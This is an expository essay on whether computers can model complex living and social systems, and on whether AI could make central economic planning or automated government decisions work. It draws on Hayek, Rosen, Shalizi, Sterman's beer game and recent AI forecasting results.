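William Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, thinks the book proves less than it claims. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), he distinguishes the claim that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems from the claim that no such method can exist. He argues that the book makes the second claim, but that its evidence is a survey of methods people have tried, and that it repeatedly refers to "known", "available" or "existing" mathematics.

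Rapaport finds no impossibility proof in the book like the one for the halting problem, where mathematicians suppose that a program can solve the problem and derive a contradiction. The book relies instead on the pessimism of great physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, but physicists before Newton could have been just as pessimistic about their own subject. Rapaport also notices that the book comes close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model reliably. Under that definition, it is trivially true that complex systems cannot be modelled reliably, and the open question is whether brains and cities are complex in that sense.

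In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith seem to concede part of his point. They write of the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models, which sounds more like a very difficult research problem than a theorem. But they still call their claim "modal and universal", meaning that it covers every possible machine, so they have not openly weakened it.

Walid Saba, an AI researcher, was more sympathetic. In his review, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), he called the book perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-level AI. He was particularly persuaded by the point that a complex system changes the environment it responds to. For example, once many self-driving cars are on the road, their collective behaviour may change the rules of driving, making data from before they arrived a poor guide.

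But Saba has two reservations about saying "never". Somebody may yet discover the mathematics that minds require, and people can build things they cannot model. For example, a programmer can write a program that rewrites itself as it runs. An ordinary computer can run it, even though no general method predicts what every program of this kind will do.

If engineers can build systems that nobody can predict, that helps people who want to build intelligent machines, but a city could end up with an unpredictable computer directing an unpredictable population. An anonymous reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) similarly suggested that the book's arguments count less against AI than against formal guarantees that AI is safe.

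Simon grants, for the sake of argument, that some complex systems cannot be modelled adequately, but he disputes the claim that people can cope without such models and computers cannot. If coping means doing as well as someone who had adequate models of the surroundings, then people do not cope either, as stock market crashes suggest. If it means muddling through, computers may be able to do that with rough models too.

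Approximate models can also work very well. Astronomers have no general formula for the motion of three or more bodies under gravity, and such systems can be chaotic. NASA nevertheless hit an asteroid 160 metres across, about 7 million miles from Earth, and changed its course. Simon gives this example but qualifies it, because the bodies in the problem stay the same, whereas the parts of an open system come and go. He points out that even NASA cannot consistently beat the stock market.

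Leaving details out of a model can even be an advantage. Rapaport borrows an example from the physicist Frank Wilczek, in which a balloonist who knew the position of every atom of gas in the balloon would have far more information than one who knew only the gas's temperature and pressure, but would find most of it a distraction.

### An organism that makes its own repairers

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen believed that he did have an argument from principle. He developed it over several decades and set it out at length in *Life Itself* (1991). It doesn't depend on chaos, or on the number of parts in an organism:

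1. An organism turns food into the materials of its body, with the help of catalysts such as enzymes.
2. The catalysts wear out, so something has to make new ones.
3. Whatever makes the new ones also wears out and has to be replaced.
4. A factory can replace the worn parts of a machine, but an organism has no factory outside it. It must therefore produce all of its own makers, in a closed loop.
5. In a computer program, Rosen argued, such a loop would become a definition that refers back to itself without end, so no program can capture it completely.
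6. Therefore no computer can fully simulate an organism.

Rosen called the closed loop "closure to efficient causation", using Aristotle's term for the maker of a thing. He accepted that computers can simulate particular aspects of an organism, but denied that any collection of such simulations captures the whole organism.

Most of Robert Rosen's critics accept that organisms produce the components that build and maintain them, but deny that this prevents computers from modelling them. *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation* (Mossio, Longo and Stewart, 2009) expresses this circular process in the lambda calculus, a mathematical notation in which a function can take other functions, or itself, as input. Self-reference is routine in the lambda calculus, and a computer can handle it.

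In *A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System*, Piedrafita and colleagues (2010) simulated a small network of chemical reactions that produces all of its own catalysts. The network kept going although the catalysts steadily decayed, and it recovered after losing one of them completely.

A pocket calculator is enough to see how this works. Suppose a cell contains two catalysts, A and B, each of which makes the other. Every hour, half of each decays, B makes 60B/(B + 40) new units of A, and A makes 60A/(A + 40) new units of B. With 80 units of each, decay and production are both 40 an hour, so the amounts stay the same. If an accident destroys all of A, the remaining B makes 40 units of A in the next hour, while B itself falls to 40. An hour later there are 50 units of each, and both keep rising towards 80. If the accident destroys both catalysts, the cell can't make more of either.

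Rosen could answer with his distinction between a simulation, which reproduces what a system does, and a model, whose causes correspond to those of the system. In the example, A and B make each other, but the programmer wrote the formulas and the calculator carries them out. Whether this matters depends on what the program is for. It might matter a great deal to somebody who wants to know if a program could be alive. But a fisheries department mainly needs to know how many fish will survive a given catch, and a simulation can get that right even though its equations do not repair themselves.

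Rosen's argument therefore gives governments little reason to expect that models of living things must fail. Biologists have continued to extend those models, and by 2026 they had simulated a whole cell. They still have no assurance that a simulation will predict how an organism responds when its parts start to interact in new ways.

### Intelligence without a model of the brain

The claim that nobody can model a living system is separate from the claim that no machine can match human intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith connect them by assuming that engineers can build a general intelligence only by reproducing the human one. Rapaport challenges this assumption by quoting the computer scientist Edward Fredkin's remark that "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly."

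By late 2026 AI could help solve long-standing problems in mathematics. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) described AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, released that November by Anthropic and then OpenAI. The theorem concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. It states that as the table grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent eventually exceeds any fixed power of the table's size. The question had been open since the late 1970s. In the same month mathematicians used AI to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers and dates from 1859.

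These results are hard to reconcile with some of what Landgrebe and Smith wrote a month earlier. In their October paper, they argued that high scores on AI tests often reflect leaked answers. They cited OpenAI's audit of 138 programming problems, which found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them and signs that models had seen some of the solutions. That is a reasonable complaint about tests, but leaked answers cannot explain a new proof. They also predicted that machines would fail on sequences of symbols absent from their training material, and a new proof is such a sequence.

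They could still reply that mathematics, like the board game Go, is a closed world with fixed rules, where a computer can check every step. They accept that machines outperform people at Go. On this reading, the proofs show extraordinary ability at one kind of work but leave open whether a machine could handle everything a person does in an ordinary week.

City streets are a better test of that. In 2021 Landgrebe and Smith used a self-driving car in downtown San Francisco as an example of a machine facing situations it could not handle, such as low-flying birds, a child chasing a ball, or a confused pedestrian in fog. Waymo's driverless cars now carry passengers there. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable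 human drivers. But California barred them from freeways in November after several drove into a construction closure, the kind of unusual situation that Landgrebe and Smith had in mind. The cars are still useful without an adequate model of everyone on the street.

None of this shows that computers can model living systems. A proof checker can confirm a proof without measurements or experiments, but a model of a worm has to agree with real worms, including worms treated in new ways. The proofs make it riskier to predict that the missing mathematics will never arrive, since machines are now settling questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades. But neither proof provides a method for predicting systems whose parts and rules change. VP ≠ VNP is itself a theorem about a limit, with exact definitions and a checked proof, and nobody has proved anything comparable about models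 of organisms or societies.

Matching human intelligence would not be enough to solve the modelling problem, because intelligent people have not solved it. A computer could equal the best economists and still not know how a country will respond to a new tax. Simon observes that the book's reasons for doubting machine intelligence resemble the economist Friedrich Hayek's reasons for doubting that central planning by humans could work.

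## The case against central direction: scattered knowledge and disputed goals

Opponents of central direction think that better models of nature wouldn't tell planners what each person knows about their own needs, or settle disagreements about goals. Suppose biologists found the missing mathematics, and a city could predict exactly how fast its reservoir will empty and which street trees will die in a drought. It would still have to decide who gets the water. A plant nursery might lose a year's stock if it can't water on Tuesday, while the house next door has a lawn that nobody looks at. The nursery's owner knows this, but the water department doesn't. Residents may also disagree about whether livelihoods, lawns or trees matter most.

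### Knowledge of time and place

The classic argument about knowledge is in Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Millions of people each know a few of the facts needed to find the best use of resources, and what they know is incomplete and often contradictory. Hayek granted that the problem would be one of pure logic if one mind knew everyone's preferences and all the available means, but no mind does.

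Hayek accepted that a panel of experts might be the best judge of scientific questions. He was concerned with more ordinary facts, such as which machine is idle, or who has surplus stock that could keep a factory going when a delivery fails. One of his examples is a shipper who earns a living by filling tramp steamers that would otherwise sail empty or half-empty.

A planner could ask everyone for reports, but whoever compiles them has to lump together things that differ in place and quality. Suppose a ministry learns that a region has 50 vans and 50 loads, and each van can carry one load. The totals match, but 30 of the vans are in the north, where there are 10 loads, and 20 are in the south, where there are 40, so 20 loads in the south have no van. The ministry could spot this problem with separate figures for north and south, but it still would not know that a van broke down this morning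 or that one customer is happy to wait until Thursday.

Some knowledge is also unspoken. A baker can feel when dough is ready but may be unable to write down a rule for it. Other knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts, since nobody can be sure that people on a street will buy rye bread until a baker tries to sell it there. The economist Don Lavoie put this kind of discovery at the centre of the dispute over socialist planning. His view, as summarised by two defenders of planning, Cottrell and Cockshott (1993), in *Calculation, Complexity And Planning*, was that planners cannot even set up the equations they would need, let alone solve so many of them.

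Hayek's alternative was the price system. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a profitable new use for tin, the price rises. Manufacturers then use less tin and buy more of its substitutes, and hardly any of them need to know why the price rose. Hayek thought it remarkable that tens of thousands of people move in the right direction without an order from anyone, though he did not claim that prices adjust perfectly.

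### Cities and forests

Statistics can sometimes make up for missing detail, as they do for life insurers. In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) used a distinction drawn by the mathematician Warren Weaver to explain why this often fails in economics. Knowing how often each kind of element occurs is enough in cases of "unorganized" complexity, but in organised complexity the outcome also depends on how particular elements are connected.

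Hayek compared the economy to a ball game between players of similar skill. Nobody can predict the winner without knowing the state of each player's attention, heart and muscles at every moment, but a spectator who knows the rules can predict the kinds of moves players will make. Hayek called such forecasts "pattern predictions". He concluded that governments should act like gardeners, who provide good conditions for growth, rather than like craftsmen, who shape an object. Some of his own claims are hard to check because the necessary information is missing. He blamed unemployment mainly on wages and prices that were out of line with one another, but admitted that nobody could measure by how much.

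Jane Jacobs, a journalist who campaigned against the demolition of old neighbourhoods, had already applied Weaver's distinction to cities in *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961). She argued that whether people use a park depends on who lives and works around it and at what hours they pass. A park surrounded only by offices is empty for most of the day, however well it is designed. She also described a planner who called Boston's North End the worst slum in the city because it had so many homes per acre, although its rates of disease, delinquency and infant death were among the lowest in Boston. She relied mostly on close observation of a few American cities. Her evidence is a good reason to distrust crude categories such as "slum", but it does not prove that a richer model of a neighbourhood must fail.

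In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James C. Scott argued that governments simplify the things they govern so that officials can count, tax and manage them. His best-known example is the planted forests of Prussia and Saxony. From the late eighteenth century, foresters there estimated how much timber a forest held by sorting its trees into standard sizes. They then began to make the forests fit their tables by clearing the undergrowth and planting rows of a single species, often Norway spruce, all of the same age. Villagers lost the firewood, fodder and medicinal plants they had gathered there, since none of these appeared in the timber accounts.

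The first crop grew very well, partly because the old mixed forest had left rich soil. The second did much worse, and some stands eventually produced 20 to 30 per cent less timber. Foresters later put up nesting boxes and brought in ants to replace the animals their predecessors had driven out. Spruce takes most of a century to mature, so anyone judging the method by its results would have approved of it for decades.

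Scott's forest example supports two conclusions. Villagers knew things about the forest that officials ignored, as Hayek would expect. But the foresters also misunderstood the soil, and with a better model of the ecosystem, they might have foreseen the harm. People who want computers to model living systems before global decisions are automated can therefore cite the same example. Scott did not oppose every plan. In his account, the worst disasters happened when an authoritarian state confidently imposed a simplified scheme on people too weak to resist it.

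### The planners' reply

In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange argued that a socialist government could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything in short supply and lowering the price of anything in surplus. Thirty years later he thought this method was old-fashioned. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he proposed to have an electronic computer solve the economy's equations "in less than a second". He regarded the market as a slow computer that solved the same equations by going through booms and slumps.

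Lange conceded that some economic processes involved so many goods, or such awkward equations, that no computer could handle them, and that the market would have to take the computer's place. He also wanted to keep markets for consumer goods and to check the computer's forecasts against what people bought.

A workshop that has to make 100 coats shows what the computer would have to do. A handmade coat takes 2 metres of cloth and 6 hours of work. A machine-made coat takes only 2 hours, but it needs 3 metres because the machine wastes cloth. If someone has already chosen the method, simple multiplication gives what the workshop needs. For example, 100 handmade coats take 200 metres and 600 hours. Choosing the method is harder. With 260 metres of cloth, the workshop needs the least labour, 360 hours, if it makes 40 coats by hand and 60 by machine.

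One more metre of cloth would let the workshop make one more coat by machine instead of by hand, saving 4 hours. A metre of cloth is worth 4 hours of work here, a figure economists call a shadow price. A tailor who knows it can see that working an extra hour to save half a metre is worthwhile, without looking at the rest of the plan. Hayek agreed that even an all-knowing planner would need numbers like this. He doubted that a real planner could know how much cloth each workshop had and how its tailors worked.

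Cottrell and Cockshott proposed a complete system that measures each product by the hours of labour it takes, including the labour in its materials. Voters would divide the economy's labour between investment, public services and personal consumption. Workers would receive certificates for their hours and spend them on consumer goods. If a chair that takes 5 hours to make keeps selling out until its price is raised to 7 hours, the planners would make more chairs, so consumers would still correct the plan through what they buy.

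To show that the calculation was feasible, Cottrell and Cockshott estimated how long a mid-1980s supercomputer running 200 million instructions a second would take to do it for 10 million products. Solving the equations directly would have taken far too long. Successive approximation was faster, and faster still if the computer skipped the inputs that a product doesn't use. For a chair, it would need to consider only wood, glue and perhaps a few dozen other things.

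Computers have since become much faster. In 2021 Cockshott and Cottrell updated the web page of their book, *Towards a New Socialism* (1993), to say that several machines could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. The fastest passed 10¹⁸ in 2022. The last column below assumes 10¹⁸ operations a second, counts each instruction as one operation and ignores the time needed to move data.

| Method | Instructions | Mid-1980s supercomputer | 10¹⁸ operations a second |
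|---|---|---|---|
| Direct solution | 10²² | About 1.5 million years | About 3 hours |
| 20 rounds of approximation | 2 × 10¹⁶ | About 3 years | 0.02 seconds |
| 20 rounds, with 100 inputs per product | 2 × 10¹¹ | 17 minutes | Less than a millionth of a second |

### How long an optimal plan would take

The table shows how long it takes to add up what a plan requires, but not how long it takes to choose the plan. The statistician Cosma Shalizi objected in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (Shalizi, 2012) that calculations of this kind assume planners have already decided how much of everything to produce, and assume there is only one way to produce it. In the workshop, these calculations would cover the multiplication but not the choice between hand and machine.

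In an earlier essay, *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (Shalizi, 2012), he had estimated how long the choice would take. He used linear programming, a method of finding the best plan when every relationship is a straight line, so that twice the output always needs twice the inputs. For the fastest methods he knew, the guaranteed number of steps is proportional to

(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε)

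where n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of constraints, such as the supply of cloth, and ε is the error that the planner will accept. If m grows in step with n, the time grows as n^3.5. Doubling the size of the economy then makes the calculation about 11 times as long. Accepting a rougher answer hardly helps: a thousand times as much error, say one part in a thousand instead of one in a million, only halves the time.

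The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983. In 2012 a good program on a desktop computer could solve a problem with that many variables in a few minutes, and Shalizi generously assumed it would take one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so a plan must treat the same product in different places as different goods. With 1,000 places there are 12 billion variables, and the calculation takes 1,000^3.5, or about 30 billion, times as long, which turns one second into about a thousand years.

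Current hardware changes this result considerably. If the original problem took 200 seconds on a desktop that performed 10¹¹ operations a second, the larger problem would take that desktop about 200,000 years. A machine that performs 10¹⁸ operations a second is ten million times as fast, so it would finish in about a week.

A week is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that millions of processors share the work perfectly. Shalizi doubted that they could. Processors can work separately only if the problem splits into parts with few connections, and almost everything in an economy competes for the same labour. If the machine ran at only 1 per cent of its full speed, the plan would take about two years. Planning in more detail, by scheduling each product for each week of the year, would multiply the number of variables by 52 and the time by about a million, which turns one week into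 20,000 years.

However, better algorithms could shorten these times a great deal. The formula gives an upper limit, and real problems are often easier. The mathematician Martin Grötschel calculated that a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for roughly 43,000. A similar advance would let a plan that takes two years to compute be solved in minutes.

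Real economies also have nonlinear relationships. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a crew and most of its fuel even when it is nearly empty, and planners can't schedule half a flight. Shalizi pointed out that no general method solves large problems of this kind quickly. Setting only the prices and leaving the rest to firms would not avoid the difficulty, because finding the best prices was, as far as anyone knew, as hard as finding the best plan. Planners could split the economy into many small problems and ignore some of the connections between them, but the processor solving each problem would then behave much like a firm in a market.

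Computing power is therefore a weaker objection than it was in 2012, at least to a coarse plan. Shalizi himself called the problem one of scale rather than principle, and Hayek said in 1974 that computers could easily do the sums if somebody supplied the facts. However fast computers become, planners still have to get accurate data, and somebody still has to decide what the plan is for.

### Whether AI can gather the knowledge

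Soviet planners knew the problem of bad data well. Said (2016), in *Optimizing things in the USSR*, repeats a researcher's complaint from a 1973 book on Soviet planning that cleaning data took 90 per cent of his time, leaving 10 per cent for modelling. The Soviet Union never built OGAS, a proposed national computer network for economic planning, but the network could only have delivered the same figures faster.

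People may also lie to planners, for instance to get an easier target. Suppose 1,000 factories of equal size report their capacity. If each makes an honest random error of about 10 per cent, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically wrong by about 0.3 per cent. But if each understates its capacity by 10 per cent, the total is 10 per cent too low. Shalizi noted that planners have mathematical methods for coping with random errors but no good ones for coping with lies.

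AI may help with some of this. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It turns local knowledge into data that others can copy, for example by reading old records or learning a skilled worker's habits from transcripts. It also lets headquarters take in far more information at once.

They illustrate the argument with a model of a company that has a headquarters and N local managers. If only the managers can hold the local knowledge, the company does better when they own their own equipment. A café manager who owns the ovens, for instance, has more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. If AI can transfer the knowledge, central ownership is certain to do better when

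λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here λ is the factor by which coordination from headquarters multiplies the value of each manager's effort, K is the number of local businesses that headquarters can keep track of, and α is the share of that effort's value that a manager could realise alone. With 100 cafés and α = 0.5, coordination has to make effort about 15 times as valuable if headquarters can keep track of only 10 cafés, but 1.5 times is enough if AI lets it keep track of all 100.

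Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give examples from before modern AI. In the 1980s a computer at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies sent shops instructions on when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Companies thus already direct large parts of market economies centrally, which Hayek's essay makes easy to forget.

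A cookie chain is still very different from a national economy. It buys flour at prices set by other people's choices, its owners know that they want profit, and customers can go elsewhere if the computer is wrong. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Goldfarb doubts that their model supports sweeping conclusions about command economies. He also thinks AI could decentralise decisions. For example, much of a franchise's unspoken knowledge about marketing and supply chains sits at headquarters, and AI could give it to an independent restaurant. Whether AI does more to centralise or decentralise decisions may depend on who has access to the best systems. Khaleej Times' *Would AI-enabled communism work* raises the possibility that a few large AI companies, rather than a government, will centralise information.

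Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that some knowledge will stay local, including knowledge of rare situations with little data. They expect such cases to matter less as AI improves, which is reasonable for knowledge that people already have. Knowledge that people create by acting is harder to centralize. Walmart's tills record what customers chose from its shelves, not what they would have bought from a shop that nobody has opened. A central computer could run its own trials, such as selling rye bread in 20 streets, but it would first have to generate the idea. If anyone can open a bakery, only one person in the city needs to think of selling rye bread.

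### Goals in dispute

Even with perfect data, a computer could not work out what to aim for. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, distinguished "tame" problems from "wicked" ones. Finding a checkmate in chess is tame because everyone agrees on what counts as a solution. Street crime is wicked because people disagree about what the problem is. Someone who blames it on too few police and someone who blames it on too few jobs will also disagree about whether a policy has solved it. Cities also cannot easily experiment, because they cannot restore a neighbourhood after building a motorway through it.

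Not all government problems are wicked. Nearly everyone wants safe drinking water, and scheduling the pumps is mostly an engineering task. But larger decisions usually involve goals people disagree about. Defenders of planning have tended to leave the choice of those goals to others. Cockshott's *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* takes the plan's requirements as given, and his later scheme with Cottrell leaves the broad ones to democratic politics.

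Voting doesn't always produce a goal for the computer to pursue. Suppose a city can afford only one project, and its three districts, each with one vote, rank the options differently:

| District | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | Clinic | Park | Road |
| East | Park | Road | Clinic |
| South | Road | Clinic | Park |

The clinic beats the park, the park beats the road, and the road beats the clinic, each by two votes to one. Whatever the computer picks, two of the three districts would prefer another option. The city can still decide, for example by letting the mayor break the deadlock, but the result then depends on the procedure as well as on what residents want.

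Shalizi also pointed out that voters cannot study a plan with billions of entries, so they would have to choose between summaries, such as "more health care, fewer cars". Officials or a computer would then fill in the rest. Deciding whether "more health care" means hip operations or rural clinics is also a choice between values, although it may look technical.

A government can't avoid these arguments by picking one measure to maximise, because the decision can depend on which measure it picks. Suppose a new bus timetable saves 9,900 passengers 2 minutes a day each but adds an hour a day to the journeys of 100 people in a distant suburb. In total, passengers gain 19,800 minutes and lose 6,000, so a computer programmed to minimise average travel time would adopt the timetable. A computer programmed to protect the worst-served passengers would reject it, even with the same data and the same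 accurate forecast. Giving the suburb's minutes extra weight could reverse the first computer's decision, but someone would have to choose the weight.

Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) write in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that no established science can determine which goal a government should optimise. They call a goal based on a single measure a gross oversimplification and warn that a society run on data may neglect things that are hard to measure, such as trust, friendship and freedom. They make these points briefly, in a list of challenges, without arguing for them at length. Hayek made a similar complaint in his Nobel lecture, saying that economists treat whatever they can measure as if it were important.

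Markets also face the problem of disputed goals. They respond to what people can pay for, so a rich household's wish for a second swimming pool can count for more than a poor household's need for drinking water. Shalizi thinks full central planning is unworkable, but he regards ranking needs by ability to pay as a choice of values too, and an ugly one. He would use both markets and public provision, and expects many experiments with them to fail.

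He also distinguishes planning a whole economy from narrower kinds of control. A central bank sets an interest rate for an entire country, but it doesn't tell each firm what to build. A fisheries department can limit the total catch and let captains trade permits. It doesn't need to know which captain has a broken engine or which harbour has a spare crew, because the captains can act on that knowledge themselves. The department still has to decide how many fish to leave in the sea for later years, and who receives the first permits.

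## The case for acting on incomplete models

A fisheries department that waits for a better model is still making a decision. If it sets no quota, boats catch whatever they can, and if it repeats last year's quota, it is assuming that the stock hasn't changed much.

People who oppose waiting argue that the official who would otherwise decide also has an incomplete model, so the computer should be judged by whether it decides better than the official. They would let it act if it does, provided someone measures the results and corrects errors in time. Their argument therefore depends a good deal on how well people decide.

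### Unwritten models

The environmental scientist Donella Meadows argued in *Computer Modeling* that every decision rests on a simplified picture of the world. She called the pictures in people's heads "mental models", a term from Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

Meadows thought written models had several advantages over mental ones. Other people can criticise them, and a computer can keep track of thousands of numbers, while a person can manage about seven. Writing a model also forces people to check what they think they know. A team modelling Korean agriculture noticed that the reported harvests exactly matched those in the five-year plan. The agency that wrote the plan also collected the harvest data, and nobody had noticed the match for a decade.

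But she was scathing about most of the models she knew. Of 14 models of the world or of single countries, she could properly criticise only the four whose equations she could see and understand in full. She guessed that even the makers of two others could no longer examine them, because they had lost the programs. One modeller concluded that the United States would face no serious resource shortage for 30 years, without noticing that his figures gave the country 150 per cent of the world's known copper.

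Meadows was happy for computers to plan postal delivery routes, where the goal is clear and people understand the system. For complex social problems, she thought modelling was still basic research that neither modellers nor their clients should push too far. Her views therefore support the claim that everyone uses incomplete models, but not the claim that governments should hand decisions to computer models, which would also require people's own models to be worse.

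### Mayors of a simulated town

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner noticed that people who write to newspapers about politics often think they could do better than the politicians. In a lecture, *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität* (Dörner, 1983), he described letting some people try by putting them in charge of simulated places, including a small town called Lohhausen. They heard about problems large and small, such as youth unemployment, poor transport links and a swimming pool that needed new tiles. They could ask for any information and had to work out for themselves what to do.

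*Complex Problem Solving* (Dörner and Funke, 2017) describes a simulated town with more than 2,000 variables, which students each governed as mayor for ten simulated years in about ten hours. *Dietrich Dorner* (2008), a blog post on one of Dörner's books, reports that many of the 48 mayors ruined the town's economy, while others left the town prosperous and content.

The unsuccessful mayors tended to take up whatever problem was most conspicuous, then drop it when another caught their attention. The successful ones kept to their priorities, made more decisions, and supported each main decision with others, for example by arranging finance as well as building work to relieve a housing shortage. They also thought more often about whether their own approach was working. When things went badly in Dörner's simulations, some players threatened to execute factory workers for sabotage. Others developed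 headaches, forgot appointments or overslept.

Dörner compared the best players with the worst to make the differences visible, so a typical mayor was probably less strange than these examples suggest. He also reported that intelligence didn't explain who succeeded, but this is disputed. Funke's *Experimental Research on Complex Problem Solving* (1995) describes a later experiment with another simulated world, in which all seven scales of an intelligence test were related to performance.

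Some of the mayors received one of two kinds of training in strategy. They found it useful, but Funke reports that they controlled the town no better than the mayors who had none. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to improve government by training officials.

Lohhausen is weaker evidence for automation than it first appears. The psychologists didn't compare the students with a computer mayor, and the students had no staff, no predecessors and no experience of running a town. The town was also a simplified model, so a mayor who understood real towns well could have failed because of the programmers' misunderstandings. Dörner and Funke also list "acting directly on current feedback" among the typical failures in complex situations, which is a problem for people who expect to manage with a rough model and frequent corrections.

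### Ordering too much beer

John Sterman, a management researcher at MIT, compared people with a rule that a computer could follow. In the game he analysed in *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each orders beer from the next in line and receives it some weeks later. Each week, a case in stock costs a player 50 cents, and a case owed to a customer costs a dollar. The players are told not to talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what the public buys.

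The public's behaviour could hardly be simpler. It buys 4 cases a week at first, then 8 cases a week from week 5 until the end. Yet the breweries' orders rose to a peak of 32 cases a week on average, around week 20. Most players first ran out of beer, then had far too much of it. On average, a team's costs were ten times those of Sterman's rule, which used only the information available to each player:

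order = expected sales + a × (target − stock − b × beer on order)

If the result is negative, the order is zero. The number a sets how quickly the rule corrects a shortage, and b is the fraction of the beer already on its way that the rule counts. The best value for b was 1, but the players averaged 0.34.

Suppose a player is 30 cases short, orders two-thirds of the shortage each week on top of normal sales, and waits three weeks for a delivery. If the player ignores beer already on order, the shortage looks the same every week, so the player orders 20 extra cases in each of those weeks, twice what is needed in total. Sterman compared this player to a hungry diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes. A player who counts the beer on order requests 20 extra cases, then about 7, then about 2.

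Sterman had records from 48 games but kept only the 11 with few bookkeeping errors, which gave him 44 players. The worst-played games had slightly more errors, so if anything his results overstate how well people played. The players were students and business executives, including senior executives of a large computer company.

Sterman's rule had a big advantage because he found its best settings by simulating the game with many different values, whereas the players had one attempt. To remove this advantage, he also worked out which settings best described each player's own orders, then let the rule play with those. Costs fell by only about 5 per cent. So computers gained a little by being consistent, but most of the tenfold difference came from a better policy, which a person who understood the game could also adopt.

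Few players seemed likely to find it unaided. After the game, Sterman asked them to sketch what customers had bought, and most drew a large rise followed by a fall. They blamed customers for swings that they and their teammates had caused, and many thought they needed better forecasts. A perfect forecast would not have helped a player who kept forgetting about beer already on order. This is probably the experiment's best result for supporters of acting now, because it suggests that people can repeat a mistake for years without learning from it.

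The rule beat the players even though its model was very incomplete, with no account of beer drinkers or of the other three players' thinking. But Sterman knew how the game worked and which delay mattered, whereas a government that automates a real supply chain has to find the delays first.

### Prediction without mechanism

With machine learning, a computer might succeed even if no one has found the mechanism. Weather forecasting is a good test because the traditional method relies heavily on mechanism. Meteorologists solve equations for the movement of air, heat and water. A machine-learned model uses decades of records, rather than those equations, to learn how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another.

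In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which supplies many national weather services, began running a machine-learning model alongside its physics-based one. The new model was more accurate on many standard measures, including the tracks of tropical storms, and needed far less computing power per forecast.

This success still depended partly on physics-based models. One helped meteorologists reconstruct the past weather that the new model learned from, and another helped them estimate the state of the atmosphere at the start of each forecast. Learned models can also go wrong when the weather is unlike anything in the records. In a 2025 experiment, a team led by University of Chicago researchers removed the stronger hurricanes from a model's training data, and the model underestimated the strongest storms. It did better when its training data included strong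 storms from a different ocean.

Computers have also become good at forecasting human affairs, which have no equations like those for the movement of air. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the forecasting site Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots. A typical question, from an earlier round, was how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, which is close to a tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time.

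| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A government would need to choose its bot carefully. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, and four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. But few ministries have even one professional forecaster, so a good bot may well predict events better than the officials it would advise.

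Another comparison supports the same conclusion but is harder to interpret. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a near-tie between AI models and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. Some ForecastBench questions already have betting markets, and the benchmark gives forecasters the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August reliably beat that price, after allowing for the number of tests. Two came close, an entry called Cassi and the median superforecaster.

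On forecasting questions that already have a market price, a forecaster can do about as well as the best forecasters by copying that price, because it combines knowledge scattered among many people, as Hayek argued prices do. A tie between AI and superforecasters on these questions is therefore only modest evidence that either understands the events.

More importantly for governments, these forecasts mostly predict what will happen, not what would happen if someone intervened. A bot can be excellent at predicting next month's unemployment without being able to predict how a new tax would affect it. It would pass the first test of an adequate model, perhaps for the wrong reasons, without having been given the second.

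### What waiting costs

If machines already make better decisions than people in some area, waiting for a better system harms people in the meantime. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give the example of people resisting self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but object to preserving the status quo for its own sake.

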